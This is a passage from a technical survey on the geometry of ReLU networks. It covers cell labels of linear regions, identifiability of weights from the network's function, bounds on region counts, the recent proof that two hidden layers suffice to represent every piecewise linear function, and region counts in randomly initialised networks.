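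*Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions of ReLU* (Masden, 2022) labels each cell with a sign sequence that has one entry for each hidden neuron: + where the preactivation is positive, − where it is negative and 0 where it is zero. No two cells have the same label. For almost all networks, the number of zeros in a cell's label equals the input dimension minus the cell's dimension. In the plane, a region has no zeros, an edge has one and a corner has two. The table gives the signs at the corners of the four-neuron network.

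| Corner | Signs of h₁, h₂, g₁, g₂ | Regions that meet there |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 0 − − | 11 00, 10 00, 01 00, 00 00 |
| (0, 1) | 0 + 0 − | 11 10, 11 00, 01 10, 01 00 |
| (0.5, 0) | + 0 − 0 | 11 01, 11 00, 10 01, 10 00 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | + + 0 0 | 11 11, 11 10, 11 01, 11 00 |
| (1, 0) | + 0 0 + | 11 11, 11 01, 10 11, 10 01 |

The last column follows from the middle one. Replacing both zeros with every combination of signs gives the four regions around the corner, and replacing only one gives the edges that end there. Together, the five corners give all ten regions. Masden proves that for almost all networks whose complex has corners, the signs of the corners determine every cell and which cells touch.

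Cell C is a face of cell D exactly when replacing each zero in C's label with the corresponding entry of D's label gives D's label. For the corner + + 0 0 and the region + + + −, the result is + + + −, so the corner belongs to the region. For the same corner and the region − + + −, the result is again + + + −, which is not the region's label, so the two do not touch.

On/off patterns alone do not determine which regions share a wall. Take one input x and two first-layer neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 3). A second-layer neuron doubles the first output, subtracts the second and adds 2, so its preactivation equals |x| − 1 for x above −3. From left to right, the patterns are 001, 011, 010, 110 and 111, with the second-layer neuron last. The patterns 011 and 111 differ only in the first neuron, yet their regions lie on opposite sides of the interval from −1 to 1. On a shared wall, the first neuron's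 preactivation would be zero and the other two positive (label 0 + +). The first preactivation is zero only at x = 0, where the second-layer neuron's preactivation is negative (label 0 + −).

Masden proves that two networks can have the same set of on/off patterns but different complexes. The networks' decision boundaries, where the output is zero, can differ so much that neither can be deformed into the other. For networks without biases, Finkel and colleagues find that the set of patterns determines the labelled complex when there is one hidden layer, but may not when there are more. Their counterexample has three inputs, a first hidden layer of four neurons and a second of one.

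Working from corners also helps with rounding errors. Masden's algorithm finds each corner by solving a system of linear equations, one for each boundary that passes through it. The choice of equations determines which entries in the corner's label are zero, so a computed value of 0.0000001 cannot turn a zero into a plus.

### One layer as a projection onto a cone

For a layer with as many neurons as inputs and an invertible weight matrix, *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* describes what happens to the points of the input space. The n hyperplanes of such a layer meet at a single point, x₀. If one leaves out hyperplane i, the others meet along a line through x₀. Moving along this line changes only the preactivation of neuron i. Let aᵢ* be the step along it that raises this preactivation by 1. Every input then has the form

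x = x₀ + z₁a₁* + … + zₙaₙ*,

where z₁, …, zₙ are its preactivations.

A ReLU layer projects its input onto the cone where no preactivation is negative, then applies the affine map Wx + b. Replacing each negative preactivation z with zero is equivalent to moving the input point parallel to the corresponding vectors aᵢ* until it reaches this cone. The affine map then maps the cone onto the part of feature space with no negative coordinates.

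The projection does not generally send an input to the nearest point of the cone. Suppose the two preactivations are x and x + y, so that a₁* = (1, −1) and a₂* = (0, 1). The input (1, −3) has preactivations 1 and −2. Setting the negative preactivation to zero moves the input to (1, −1), but the nearest point of the cone is (2, −2).

The hyperplanes divide input space into 2ⁿ sectors, and only one of them, the interior of the cone, keeps its full dimension after passing through the layer. With 20 inputs and 20 neurons, that is one in about a million, although the data need not be spread evenly over the sectors.

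The same picture gives the number of flat pieces in a second-layer neuron's boundary. The boundary enters a sector only if at least one of the first-layer neurons that are on in that sector has a weight opposite in sign to the second-layer neuron's bias. If m of the n weights have the same sign as the bias, the boundary misses 2^m sectors and has 2ⁿ − 2^m pieces. The paper proves this count for the decision boundary of a network with one hidden layer, apart from exceptional weights. In the four-neuron network, m is 0 for g₁, whose boundary has three pieces, and 1 for g₂, whose boundary has two.

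The cone also shows, in the simplest case, why boundaries in narrow networks cannot close up. Suppose first-layer neuron i has a zero or negative preactivation at some point on a second-layer boundary. Moving from there in the direction −aᵢ* lowers only this preactivation, so the first layer's output stays the same and the whole ray lies in the boundary. If all first-layer preactivations are positive at the point, the boundary is locally a flat slice through the cone. This slice either extends to infinity or reaches a face of the cone, where some preactivation is zero and such a ray starts.

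### Reading weights from creases

Suppose that someone can evaluate a network's output at any input but cannot see its weights. Every crease in the graph of the output lies on some neuron's boundary, so the creases give information about the weights. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer along with their connections does not change the output. Neither does multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. This rescaling reduces the number of recoverable quantities by one for each hidden neuron, so an observer can recover at most 11 independent quantities from the four-neuron network, which has 15 weights and biases.

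The creases of a piecewise linear function show whether one hidden layer is enough to compute it. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope changes by the same amount everywhere along a given hyperplane. Fu proves the converse for networks without biases and with rational weights. If the change of slope is constant along every full hyperplane that contains a crease, then one hidden layer can compute the function. The four-neuron network fails this test. When one crosses the x-axis upwards, its slope in the y direction stays the same to the left of x = 0.5, drops by 2 between 0.5 and 1, and drops by 1 further right.

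A crossing can show which of two boundaries comes from the earlier layer. Where boundaries from different layers cross and all four creases are visible, two of the creases form a straight line and the other two form a bend. Grillo and Montúfar prove that, for networks in general position, the straight pair belongs to the earlier neuron. At the corner (1, 0) of the four-neuron network, the x-axis is straight and the boundary of g₁ bends, so the x-axis comes from an earlier layer than g₁.

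The bend then determines a weight. Below the axis, the boundary of g₁ is x − 1 = 0, and above it, the boundary is x + y − 1 = 0. The added term, y, is the preactivation of h₂. Huang's formula therefore implies that g₁ assigns equal weight to h₁ and h₂, once they are scaled to have incoming weights of length 1. At (0.5, 0), the boundary of g₂ changes from x − 0.5 = 0 to x − y − 0.5 = 0, so its two weights have equal size and opposite signs.

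In 2020, Rolnick and Kording used such observations to develop a procedure for reconstructing networks. It requires a part of input space where every piece of every boundary is visible as a crease and where each neuron's boundary crosses those of all neurons in the adjacent layers. As Grillo and Montúfar restate the result, two networks that both satisfy these conditions and compute the same function have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling, except that the side of the boundary on which each neuron in the last hidden layer is active remains undetermined. This result alone does not rule out a network that computes the same function but violates the conditions.

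Grillo and Montúfar close both gaps for networks in general position. They show that the output determines whether a slightly stronger version of the conditions holds, so any other generic network with the same output must satisfy them too. They use the identity ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z to show that the output also determines on which side of its boundary each neuron is active. Switching a neuron's active side adds a linear term to the output. For the function to stay the same, the terms from all the switched neurons would have to cancel, and general position rules this out.

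Without general position, the creases may not determine which layer a boundary comes from. Grillo and Montúfar give the example min(0, max(y − x + 1, −y)), whose creases are three rays from the point (1, 0). For each ray, they construct a network that computes this function, in which that ray comes from the first hidden layer and the other two come from the second.

### Hidden symmetries

Grillo and Montúfar's main theorem covers every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two. Each such architecture has an open set of identifiable weights, meaning weights that the network's function determines up to reordering and rescaling. Because the set is open, any sufficiently small change to weights in it leaves them identifiable. The "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, not weights.

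The proof constructs such a network layer by layer. Within a chosen region, the boundaries of each layer are almost parallel, and the next layer's boundaries cross all of them. At least one neuron in each layer is on at every relevant input, so no crease disappears. The family of functions for a given architecture therefore has dimension equal to the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. For the four-neuron network's architecture, this dimension is 11, which matches the upper limit found above.

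Many architectures also have an open set of weights with hidden symmetries. If two neurons in the last hidden layer are on for every input that reaches them, their joint contribution to the output is a single affine map. This map stays the same when their incoming weights and biases are multiplied by an invertible 2 × 2 matrix M close to the identity, and their outgoing weights by its inverse. Two of M's four degrees of freedom only rescale the neurons, which leaves a two-dimensional family of different networks that compute the same function.

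Grillo and Montúfar prove that such a network need not contain a superfluous neuron. With at least two hidden layers, four neurons in the last of them and two outputs, the functions from their construction form a family whose dimension is only two below the maximum. Removing any neuron from the architecture lowers that maximum by at least three, so most of these functions need every neuron, even though they do not determine the weights.

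An open set can be very small, and Grillo and Montúfar leave the volume of the identifiable set as an open question. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives a detailed answer for networks with two hidden layers, counting the output layer as the third. Its description is complete when the first hidden layer is no wider than the input.

They also identify a symmetry that arises only when layers combine. Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), and a single second-layer neuron computes ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) − 1). This neuron is on only where x is greater than 1, so the first layer's line x = 0 leaves no crease in the output. Replacing ReLU(x) with ReLU(x − 0.5) and changing the second-layer bias from −1 to −0.5 moves that line to x = 0.5 without changing the function. In general, a first-layer neuron's hyperplane can slide in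 this way if every second-layer neuron has a positive weight on that neuron's output, and its other weights and its bias are all negative.

For networks in general position, Gegenfurtner and colleagues reduce identifiability to the signs of the second layer's weights and biases. The function fails to determine the weights exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- Some second-layer neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it is never on.
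- Some second-layer neuron has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it is always on.
- All second-layer neurons have a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and all their other weights and biases are negative.

The four-neuron network meets none of them, so its function determines all its weights, up to reordering and rescaling, among networks of the same shape in general position. Its second layer has six weights and biases, and 34 of their 64 possible sign combinations pass the test, so just over half of all networks of this shape, by volume, are identifiable. The share rises quickly with width. For networks with ten neurons in each hidden layer and at least ten inputs, the bounds of Gegenfurtner and colleagues put it between 99.0 and 99.5 per cent.

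Checking the layers of a deeper network two at a time is not enough to show that the network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks with three hidden layers in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the three together are not. The first layer's outputs may never reach the part of feature space where a later neuron's weights could be determined.

These percentages treat all combinations of signs as equally likely, but training need not make them so. Similarly, the theorems about shape establish that a boundary can close up or split, and that it almost never fills a region, but not how often boundaries close up or split in networks trained in practice. Estimating that requires computing the boundaries of particular networks. Masden did this for the decision boundaries of small networks with random weights. Greater width alone did not make the boundaries'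 topology more complex, but greater width combined with depth did.

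## What is proved about the largest number of regions, and what depth adds

The largest number of regions a network can have depends on how many neurons it has and how many layers they form. With two inputs, twelve neurons in a single layer make at most 79 regions, while three layers of four can make at least 176, and the gap grows exponentially as layers are added. Whether depth also lets networks compute new functions was an open question until October 2026. It does, but only up to two hidden layers, after which adding layers can only reduce the number of neurons needed.

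### The count for one layer

A layer of m neurons cuts its n-dimensional input space along m hyperplanes. Let R(m, n) be the largest number of regions they can make. Suppose m − 1 hyperplanes in general position are already in place and we add one more. The older hyperplanes divide the new one into R(m − 1, n − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one old region in two. Therefore

R(m, n) = R(m − 1, n) + R(m − 1, n − 1).

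In the plane, the first line adds one region, the second adds two, and so on, so four lines give 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11. In general the recursion has the solution

R(m, n) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m hyperplanes, and is zero if i is larger than m. For lines in a plane, this is one plus the number of lines plus the number of crossing points. Four lines give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11, and the eight lines in the Jane Street example give 1 + 8 + 28 = 37. Montúfar and colleagues take the formula from a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky, which also states that only hyperplanes in general position reach this number.

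If there are no more neurons than inputs, the sum is 2^m and every on/off pattern occurs. With many more neurons than inputs, the sum grows roughly like mⁿ/n!, so with two inputs, doubling the neurons roughly quadruples the regions. Serra and colleagues refine this count by stopping the sum at C(m, r) when the layer's weight matrix has rank r, which becomes important in deeper networks. With rank 1, for example, the m hyperplanes are parallel and make only m + 1 regions.

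### How folding multiplies regions

When a layer folds several regions onto the same image, a single cut made by a later layer appears in all of them. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio used this in 2013 to show that deep networks can have exponentially more regions than shallow networks with the same number of neurons. Montúfar and colleagues strengthened the result in 2014.

Their construction folds each input coordinate separately. The function ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 at x = 2, so it folds the interval from 0 to 2 onto the interval from 0 to 1. Adding 2 ReLU(x − 2) makes the function rise again after x = 2. Continuing this pattern, p neurons can fold p unit intervals onto the interval from 0 to 1. Adding and subtracting these terms needs no extra layer, because the next layer already computes weighted sums.

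With two inputs and four neurons per layer, two neurons in the first layer fold x and the other two fold y. The square where x and y both run from 0 to 2 consists of four unit squares, and the first layer maps all four onto the same unit square. The second layer folds that square in the same way at half the scale, so 16 small squares in the input plane share one image. The third layer cuts this image along four lines in general position, dividing it into 11 regions. Each of the 16 squares contains a copy of all 11, which gives 16 × 11 = 176 regions.

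For n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of width n, with n at least n₀, Montúfar and colleagues prove that some choice of weights gives at least

⌊n/n₀⌋^(n₀(L − 1)) × R(n, n₀)

linear regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For the example this is 2⁴ × 11 = 176. In the 2013 bound, each extra layer multiplied the count by about n/n₀. Folding all the coordinates at once raises this factor to the power n₀, which here means 4 instead of 2. The table compares layers of four neurons with a single layer of the same total size, again for two inputs.

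| Layers of four | Neurons | Regions that some weights reach | Most regions in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 8 | 44 | 37 |
| 3 | 12 | 176 | 79 |
| 5 | 20 | 2,816 | 211 |
| 10 | 40 | 2,883,584 | 821 |

### Ten tents in a row

With one input, a layer of two neurons can compute the tent map,

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

On the interval from 0 to 1, T rises linearly from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls linearly back to 0. T maps each half of the interval onto the whole interval, so for any function f, the graph of f(T(x)) consists of a compressed copy of f on the left and its mirror image on the right. Composing with T therefore doubles the number of linear pieces. T has two pieces, T(T(x)) has four, and T composed ten times has 2¹⁰ = 1,024, with slopes alternating between 1,024 and −1,024. A network with ten layers and 20 neurons can compute this function.

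A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 neurons to compute the same function, because each neuron contributes at most one breakpoint and 1,024 pieces have 1,023 breakpoints between them. (1,024 neurons are enough.)

The doubling depends on precise weights. A tent bends where its input equals 1/2, so it splits a rising or falling piece only if that piece crosses 1/2. If all ten tents peak at 0.9 instead of 1, with coefficients 1.8 and −3.6, some pieces further along the chain no longer cross 1/2, and the network has 628 pieces. If the tents peak at 1/2 or lower, it has two pieces. If they peak above 1, the next tent turns values above 1 into negative numbers, the ReLU after that replaces these with zero, and no later layer can bend the resulting flat stretch.

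In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) tested a similar network, a construction by Telgarsky that makes 2ⁿ teeth with 3n + 4 neurons. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases, which destroyed most of the teeth. They conclude that weights that come close to the exponential maximum number of regions are numerically unstable.

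Montúfar and colleagues had argued that the large counts are not confined to isolated choices of weights, because every linear region has some volume and a small enough change to the weights cannot remove it. For example, all 1,024 pieces survive when the tents have peaks of 0.999. But each tent has slope 2 and can double any error it receives, so the largest safe change shrinks exponentially as layers are added. The weights that give many regions therefore occupy some volume in weight space, but it may be tiny, and random weights typically give far fewer regions. Raghu and colleagues remarked in 2017 that there was no evidence that training ever produces networks like these constructions.

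### Upper bounds, and what narrow layers do to them

A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N regions, one for each possible activation pattern. The one-layer count gives a tighter bound. Inside any existing region, the next layer's boundaries are flat, so its n neurons split the region into at most R(n, n₀) parts. For three layers of four neurons with two inputs, multiplying over the layers gives at most 11³ = 1,331 regions, compared with 2¹² = 4,096 from the first bound. The folding construction gives 176 regions for this network, so the true maximum is between 176 and 1,331.

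Raghu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs n₀, the number of regions of a network with L layers of width n grows at most like n^(n₀L). If L is also fixed, the number of regions in the folding construction grows at the same rate as n increases, so no choice of weights can make the number of regions grow at a faster rate with width.

The product bound is still too generous for narrow layers, because it ignores regions that collapse, as three of the four quadrants did in the four-neuron network. Serra and colleagues take this into account. A region's image cannot have more dimensions than the number of neurons that are on in any layer it has passed through, and a layer of n neurons splits a region with a d-dimensional image into at most R(n, d) parts. Their bound for widths n₁, …, n_L is the sum of

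C(n₁, j₁) × C(n₂, j₂) × … × C(n_L, j_L)

over all allowed lists j₁, …, j_L. One can read j_l as the number of neurons in layer l that are off. It may not exceed n₀ or n_l, nor the number of neurons n_k − j_k that are on in any earlier layer k.

For a network with two inputs and three layers of two neurons each, the product bound is 4³ = 64, which is also the number of possible activation patterns. Serra and colleagues' bound is 30, and a network of this shape that they draw as an example has 20 regions.

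The order of wide and narrow layers also affects the maximum number of regions. With four inputs and four neurons, the same formula gives the following limits, each of which can be reached with suitable weights.

| Arrangement of four neurons | Most regions |
|---|---|
| One layer of 4 | 16 |
| 3, then 1 | 15 |
| 2, then 2 | 11 |
| 1, then 3 | 5 |

With one neuron in the first layer, the three later neurons can make only parallel cuts, and only on the side where the first neuron is on. Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect. They prove that when a network with two hidden layers has more inputs than either layer has neurons, moving a neuron from the first layer to the second always lowers the bound.

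The table also shows that depth can reduce the maximum. Serra and colleagues prove that if the number of inputs is at least the total number of neurons, a single layer can have more regions than the same neurons divided into several layers of equal width. As layers are added, the ratio of the deep network's maximum to the single layer's tends to zero. This applies, for example, to a network with 500 hidden neurons and 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image of a handwritten digit. Raghu and colleagues had found the opposite trend, that dividing a fixed number of neurons into more layers raises the upper bound until the layers are about three neurons wide. But their comparison holds the number of inputs fixed while the network grows, and their bound does not account for the collapsed images. The exponential advantage of depth occurs in networks with few inputs relative to their neurons.

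Hinz and van de Geer (2018), in *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds*, turn the argument into a general method. They count regions by the dimension of their image and bound how a layer can change these counts. Several earlier bounds follow as special cases, and the method gives tighter bounds for networks with many layers of the same width.

### Whether more layers allow new functions

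Region counts show how much a given number of neurons can do, but not whether a deep network can compute a function that no shallower network can, however wide. Every continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces is the output of some ReLU network, but how many layers this takes with unlimited width was an open question. The question concerns only exact computation, since a single hidden layer, if wide enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set as closely as desired.

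One hidden layer is not enough to compute max(0, x, y). This function has creases along three rays from the origin: the negative x-axis, the negative y-axis and the diagonal where x = y > 0. In a network with one hidden layer, the change of slope across a crease is the same along an entire line, so a crease cannot stop at the origin. Mukherjee and Basu proved in 2017 that computing the maximum of three numbers requires a second hidden layer.

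Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs is a sum of terms, each plus or minus the maximum of n + 1 affine functions. A network can compute these terms in parallel, so if k hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of n + 1 numbers, they are enough for every such function of n inputs.

A ReLU network can find the maximum of several numbers by comparing them in pairs. Since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) and a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a), one hidden layer can replace each pair with its maximum, halving how many numbers are left. Arora, Basu and colleagues used this to show that log₂(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, are enough to represent every continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs. Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that some of these functions need this many.

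The conjecture held in several special cases, including networks with whole-number weights. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, found a network that computes the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the conjecture required three. It followed that ⌈log₃(n − 1)⌉ + 1 hidden layers are enough for every function of n inputs. In January 2026, Safran wrote in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* that it was still unknown whether two hidden layers could compute the maximum of six numbers. By July, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) had given computer-assisted constructions that do so for twelve.

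In October, *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proved that two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of any number of inputs, and hence every continuous piecewise linear function. The paper mentions two concurrent papers that also prove the theorem. The table shows how the number of hidden layers known to be enough for functions of 784 inputs has fallen.

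| Result | Longest list whose maximum two hidden layers were known to compute | Hidden layers enough for 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout tournament | 4 | 10 |
| Bakaev and colleagues, 2025 | 5 | 8 |
| Computer-assisted constructions, July 2026 | 12 | 5 |
| Brunck and colleagues, October 2026 | any | 2 |

### Building a simplex from pyramids

The proof represents functions as polytopes. The support function of a bounded polytope P assigns to each x the largest value of p · x over all points p in P, which is always attained at a corner. The maximum of N numbers is therefore the support function of a simplex, the (N − 1)-dimensional polytope with N corners. The simplex is a segment for two numbers, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

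Operations on functions then become operations on polytopes. Adding two support functions gives the support function of the Minkowski sum of their polytopes, which is the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. Taking their maximum gives the support function of the smallest convex polytope that contains both. Subtraction has no direct counterpart, but one can move the subtracted term to the other side of the equation.

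A neuron ReLU(a · x) corresponds to the segment from the origin to a. Biases can be ignored, because doubling all the numbers doubles their maximum. One hidden layer can add and subtract segments. In the plane, sums of segments are parallelograms, hexagons and other shapes whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long. Adding a triangle to such a shape makes some opposite sides unequal, so the result is never a sum of segments. This is a second proof that one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers.

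A second hidden layer can also form the smallest convex polytope containing two such sums. Brunck and colleagues need only one simple case, which they call a paramid. It is a pyramid whose base is a parallelepiped, a slanted box of any dimension.

Cutting a polytope costs no depth. If a flat cut F divides P into A and B, the support functions satisfy

h_P + h_F = h_A + h_B.

The cut F has one dimension fewer than P, so its support function is a combination of maxima of fewer numbers. The proof is by induction on the length of the list, so the induction hypothesis covers these maxima.

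The tetrahedron shows how this works. Let its corners stand for the numbers a, b, c and d. Sliding the triangle abc along the edge from c to d sweeps out a prism, which is the Minkowski sum of a triangle and a segment. The prism consists of the tetrahedron and a pyramid with a parallelogram as its base, and the two meet in the triangle abd. In terms of functions,

max(a, b, c, d) = max(a, b, c) + max(a, b, d) + ReLU(d − c) − max(d, max(a, b) + ReLU(d − c)).

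For the numbers 5, 0, 2 and 3, the right side is 5 + 5 + 1 − 6 = 5. The last term belongs to the pyramid, and its inner comparisons use the first hidden layer while its outer comparison uses the second. The other terms involve at most three numbers.

A tournament also handles four numbers in two hidden layers, but the pyramids work for lists of any length N. Brunck and colleagues give an explicit construction, ignoring all terms of lower dimension until the end.

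1. They enlarge the simplex N times and shift it, so that its points are the lists y₁, …, y_N that add up to zero and contain no number below −1.
2. They cut it wherever a coordinate is zero. Only the pieces with a single negative coordinate contribute, and each of these is a copy of the original simplex.
3. They define a pyramid for each choice of one coordinate v, an ordering of the other coordinates and a set of marked positions in that ordering. The number of marks determines whether the pyramid counts as plus or minus one.
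4. They show that, when one adds up these contributions at a given point, the total depends only on how many of the point's coordinates are positive. The pyramids therefore add up to a fixed multiple of each piece from step 2.

The cancellation in step 4 comes from treating the coordinates other than y_v, in their chosen order, as the steps of a walk from 0 to −y_v. All terms cancel except those for walks that step up whenever they are below −y_v and down whenever they are above it. Such walks exist only if y_v is the smallest coordinate. In that case, each ordering of the upward steps, combined with an ordering of the downward steps, gives exactly one such walk.

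The result expresses the simplex as a signed sum of pyramids, divided by N!, plus terms of lower dimension. Because of this division, the theorem can be true even though the original conjecture holds for whole-number weights. Earlier work by Averkov, Hojny and Merkert implies that a network computing the maximum with two hidden layers must use fractions whose denominators involve every prime up to about √N.

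Brunck and colleagues also give a more abstract proof, which builds each simplex by filling in its boundary. AI models contributed to both proofs. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the concrete constructions behind the cancellation while working with the authors, and later wrote a version of the explicit proof that the proof checker Lean verifies.

### What depth still buys

Adding hidden layers beyond the second can reduce the number of neurons needed to represent a function, but it cannot make new functions representable. The size of the reduction depends on the function. The known construction for the maximum of N numbers uses a very large explicit sum, with one pyramid for each choice in step 3, or N! × 2^(N−2) pyramids. That is 960 pyramids for five numbers and about 929 million for ten, not counting the lower-dimensional terms.

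*Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) adapts the general construction of Brunck and colleagues to the maximum function and simplifies it so that building the network no longer requires recursion. Each pyramid in the construction corresponds to a caterpillar, which is a tree made of a path with leaves attached. The second layer has 2^(O(N log N)) neurons, compared with 2^(Θ(N²)) in the recursive construction that Zimmermann uses as a baseline.

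| Numbers to compare | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 16 | 9,702 |
| 10 | 56 | about 1.25 trillion |

A tournament finds the maximum of ten numbers with 31 neurons in four hidden layers. However, the comparison may overstate the value of depth, because nobody has proved that the second layer must be so large. Zimmermann does not prove a lower bound on its width that grows with N.

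A theorem by Lu, which Zimmermann extends, implies that a network with two hidden layers needs at least 498,167 neurons in the first layer to compute the maximum of 1,000 numbers exactly. A network that compares the numbers in pairs and passes the larger of each pair to the next round needs ten hidden layers, but at most 1,500 neurons in each. The maximum of 1,000 numbers has only 1,000 linear regions, one for each number that can be the largest, so counting regions does not reveal this advantage of depth.

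Safran also proves lower bounds on width for deeper networks. To compute the maximum of d numbers, for large enough d, the widest layer must have at least on the order of d² neurons with two hidden layers, d^(4/3) with three and d^(8/7) with four. If the first layer is too narrow, it leaves out some of the comparisons between the numbers. Some group of the numbers can then vary without switching any first-layer neuron on or off, as long as all the other numbers are very low. The first layer is affine on this group, so merging it into the second gives a network that computes the group's maximum with one fewer hidden layer. Repeating the argument eventually gives a network that computes the maximum of three numbers with one hidden layer, which is impossible.

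Depth provably gives an exponential reduction in the number of neurons needed for functions with very many pieces. With one input, two hidden layers of widths p and q make at most (p + 1)(q + 1) pieces. The ten tents therefore need at least 62 neurons in two hidden layers, compared with 20 neurons in ten layers. A hundred tents need 200 neurons in a hundred layers, but more than two quadrillion in two layers.

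*Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²* (2025) proves that a network with two hidden layers and a number of neurons proportional to p can exactly represent any continuous function of two inputs with p affine pieces. So with two inputs, a deep network can use far fewer neurons than one with two hidden layers only if its function has far more pieces than the deep network has neurons, as in the folding constructions.

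## How many regions a network with random weights has

A network with random weights has, on average, about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of neurons. For example, a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons has at least 34,668,544 regions if its weights follow the folding construction of Montúfar and colleagues, but only about 4,600 if its weights are random. Hanin and Rolnick explained the gap in two papers in 2019, and work from 2025 and 2026 gives the leading terms exactly for networks with one input.

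"Random weights" here usually means He initialisation, a common starting point for training ReLU networks. It draws each weight independently, with mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron. The biases are random too, but their variance differs between studies.

### Crossings on a line

In a network with one input, a new region can begin only where some neuron's preactivation crosses zero. The number of regions on an interval is therefore at most one plus the total number of crossings. Hanin and Rolnick estimate this total one neuron at a time.

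Write a neuron's preactivation as s(x) + b, where b is the bias. The neuron switches wherever the graph of s meets the horizontal line at height −b. Over a short stretch of length dx, the graph covers a range of heights equal to |s′(x)| dx, where s′ is its slope. If the probability density of the bias never exceeds C, the line falls within this range with probability at most C|s′(x)| dx. Adding up the stretches gives

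expected crossings ≤ C × (total distance that s travels up and down).

If the slopes are moderate, this distance is at most a moderate multiple of the interval's length. Each neuron then adds a bounded number of crossings per unit of length, and the expected number of regions grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

A neuron can cross zero many times only if its sum s repeatedly swings widely, or repeatedly swings within a narrow band that happens to contain −b. In the last layer of the chain of ten tents, the neuron that creates the new bends has a sum made of 512 straight pieces, each running between 0 and 1 with slope 512 or −512. Its bias of −1/2 gives one crossing on every piece. Dividing the sum by 512 reduces the slopes to 1 and −1, but all the pieces then lie between 0 and 1/512. If b is random with density at most 1, −b falls in that band with probability at most 1/512, so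 the average number of crossings is at most one.

### Why depth drops out of the average

A neuron in a late layer could have steeper slopes than one in the first layer, because its input has passed through more weight matrices. He initialisation prevents this on average. At any input, ReLU switches off about half the neurons in a layer, which halves the average squared slope, and the factor of 2 in the weight variance doubles it again. The average squared length of a neuron's gradient (the vector of its slopes in each input direction) is therefore 2 in every layer, whereas the last tent neuron has a squared slope of 262,144.

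Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions along lines through the 784-dimensional input space of handwritten digit images. Before training, the count was very close to the number of neurons in every architecture they tried.

*Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner, 2025) proves that, for a random network with one input, the expected number of breakpoints per neuron over the whole input line tends to one as the width of every layer grows without limit. A first-layer neuron with preactivation wx + b crosses zero exactly once, at −b/w. A later neuron may cross several times or not at all, but it also averages one crossing in this limit.

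The formula behind this result gives the locations of the crossings as well. If the biases have standard deviation σ, a neuron in layer ℓ crosses zero between A and B on average

(1/π) × [arctan(√2 B / (σ√ℓ)) − arctan(√2 A / (σ√ℓ))]

times. Over the whole line the two arctangents differ by π, so the total is one for every ℓ and σ. Half of the expected crossings lie within σ√(ℓ/2) of the origin, so deeper neurons spread theirs more widely. With σ = 1, a neuron has on average 0.61 crossings between −1 and 1 if it is in the first layer, 0.50 in the second and 0.30 in the eighth. Depth therefore does affect the number of regions in a fixed interval around the origin, but it lowers the number contributed by each neuron.

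Kogan and colleagues work with the infinitely wide limit from the start, and a limit of this kind does not by itself determine how often a finite network's neurons switch. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, begin with the finite network. Once the earlier layers are known, a new neuron's preactivation is a straight line with Gaussian height and slope on each interval between their breakpoints. Its expected number of crossings is exactly

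(1/π) ∫ √(Q/S − (C/S)²) dt,

where S is the variance of the height at t, Q is the variance of the slope and C is the covariance of the two. Only then do Özkan and Hirsch let the widths grow, in fixed proportion to one another. They recover the arctangent formula as the leading term and extend it to other weight variances.

They tested the prediction on simulated networks with half the weight variance of He initialisation. At this variance, the slopes shrink from layer to layer, so depth lowers the count more strongly. All three networks in the table have 192 neurons.

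| Layer widths | Predicted regions between −1 and 1 | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|
| 128, 64 | 86.33 | 86.17 |
| 64, 128 | 75.67 | 74.71 |
| 64, 64, 64 | 69.06 | 68.72 |

A single layer of 192 neurons would have 97 regions on average, a value that the formula gives exactly.

These predictions count breakpoints of the output, while the formula counts switches of hidden neurons. With random weights, the two counts differ only where every neuron in a later layer is off, as happens near the origin in the second layer of the four-neuron network. At any given input, a layer of 20 neurons is entirely off with probability about one in a million, so the difference is negligible in wide networks.

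### From breakpoints to boundaries and cubes

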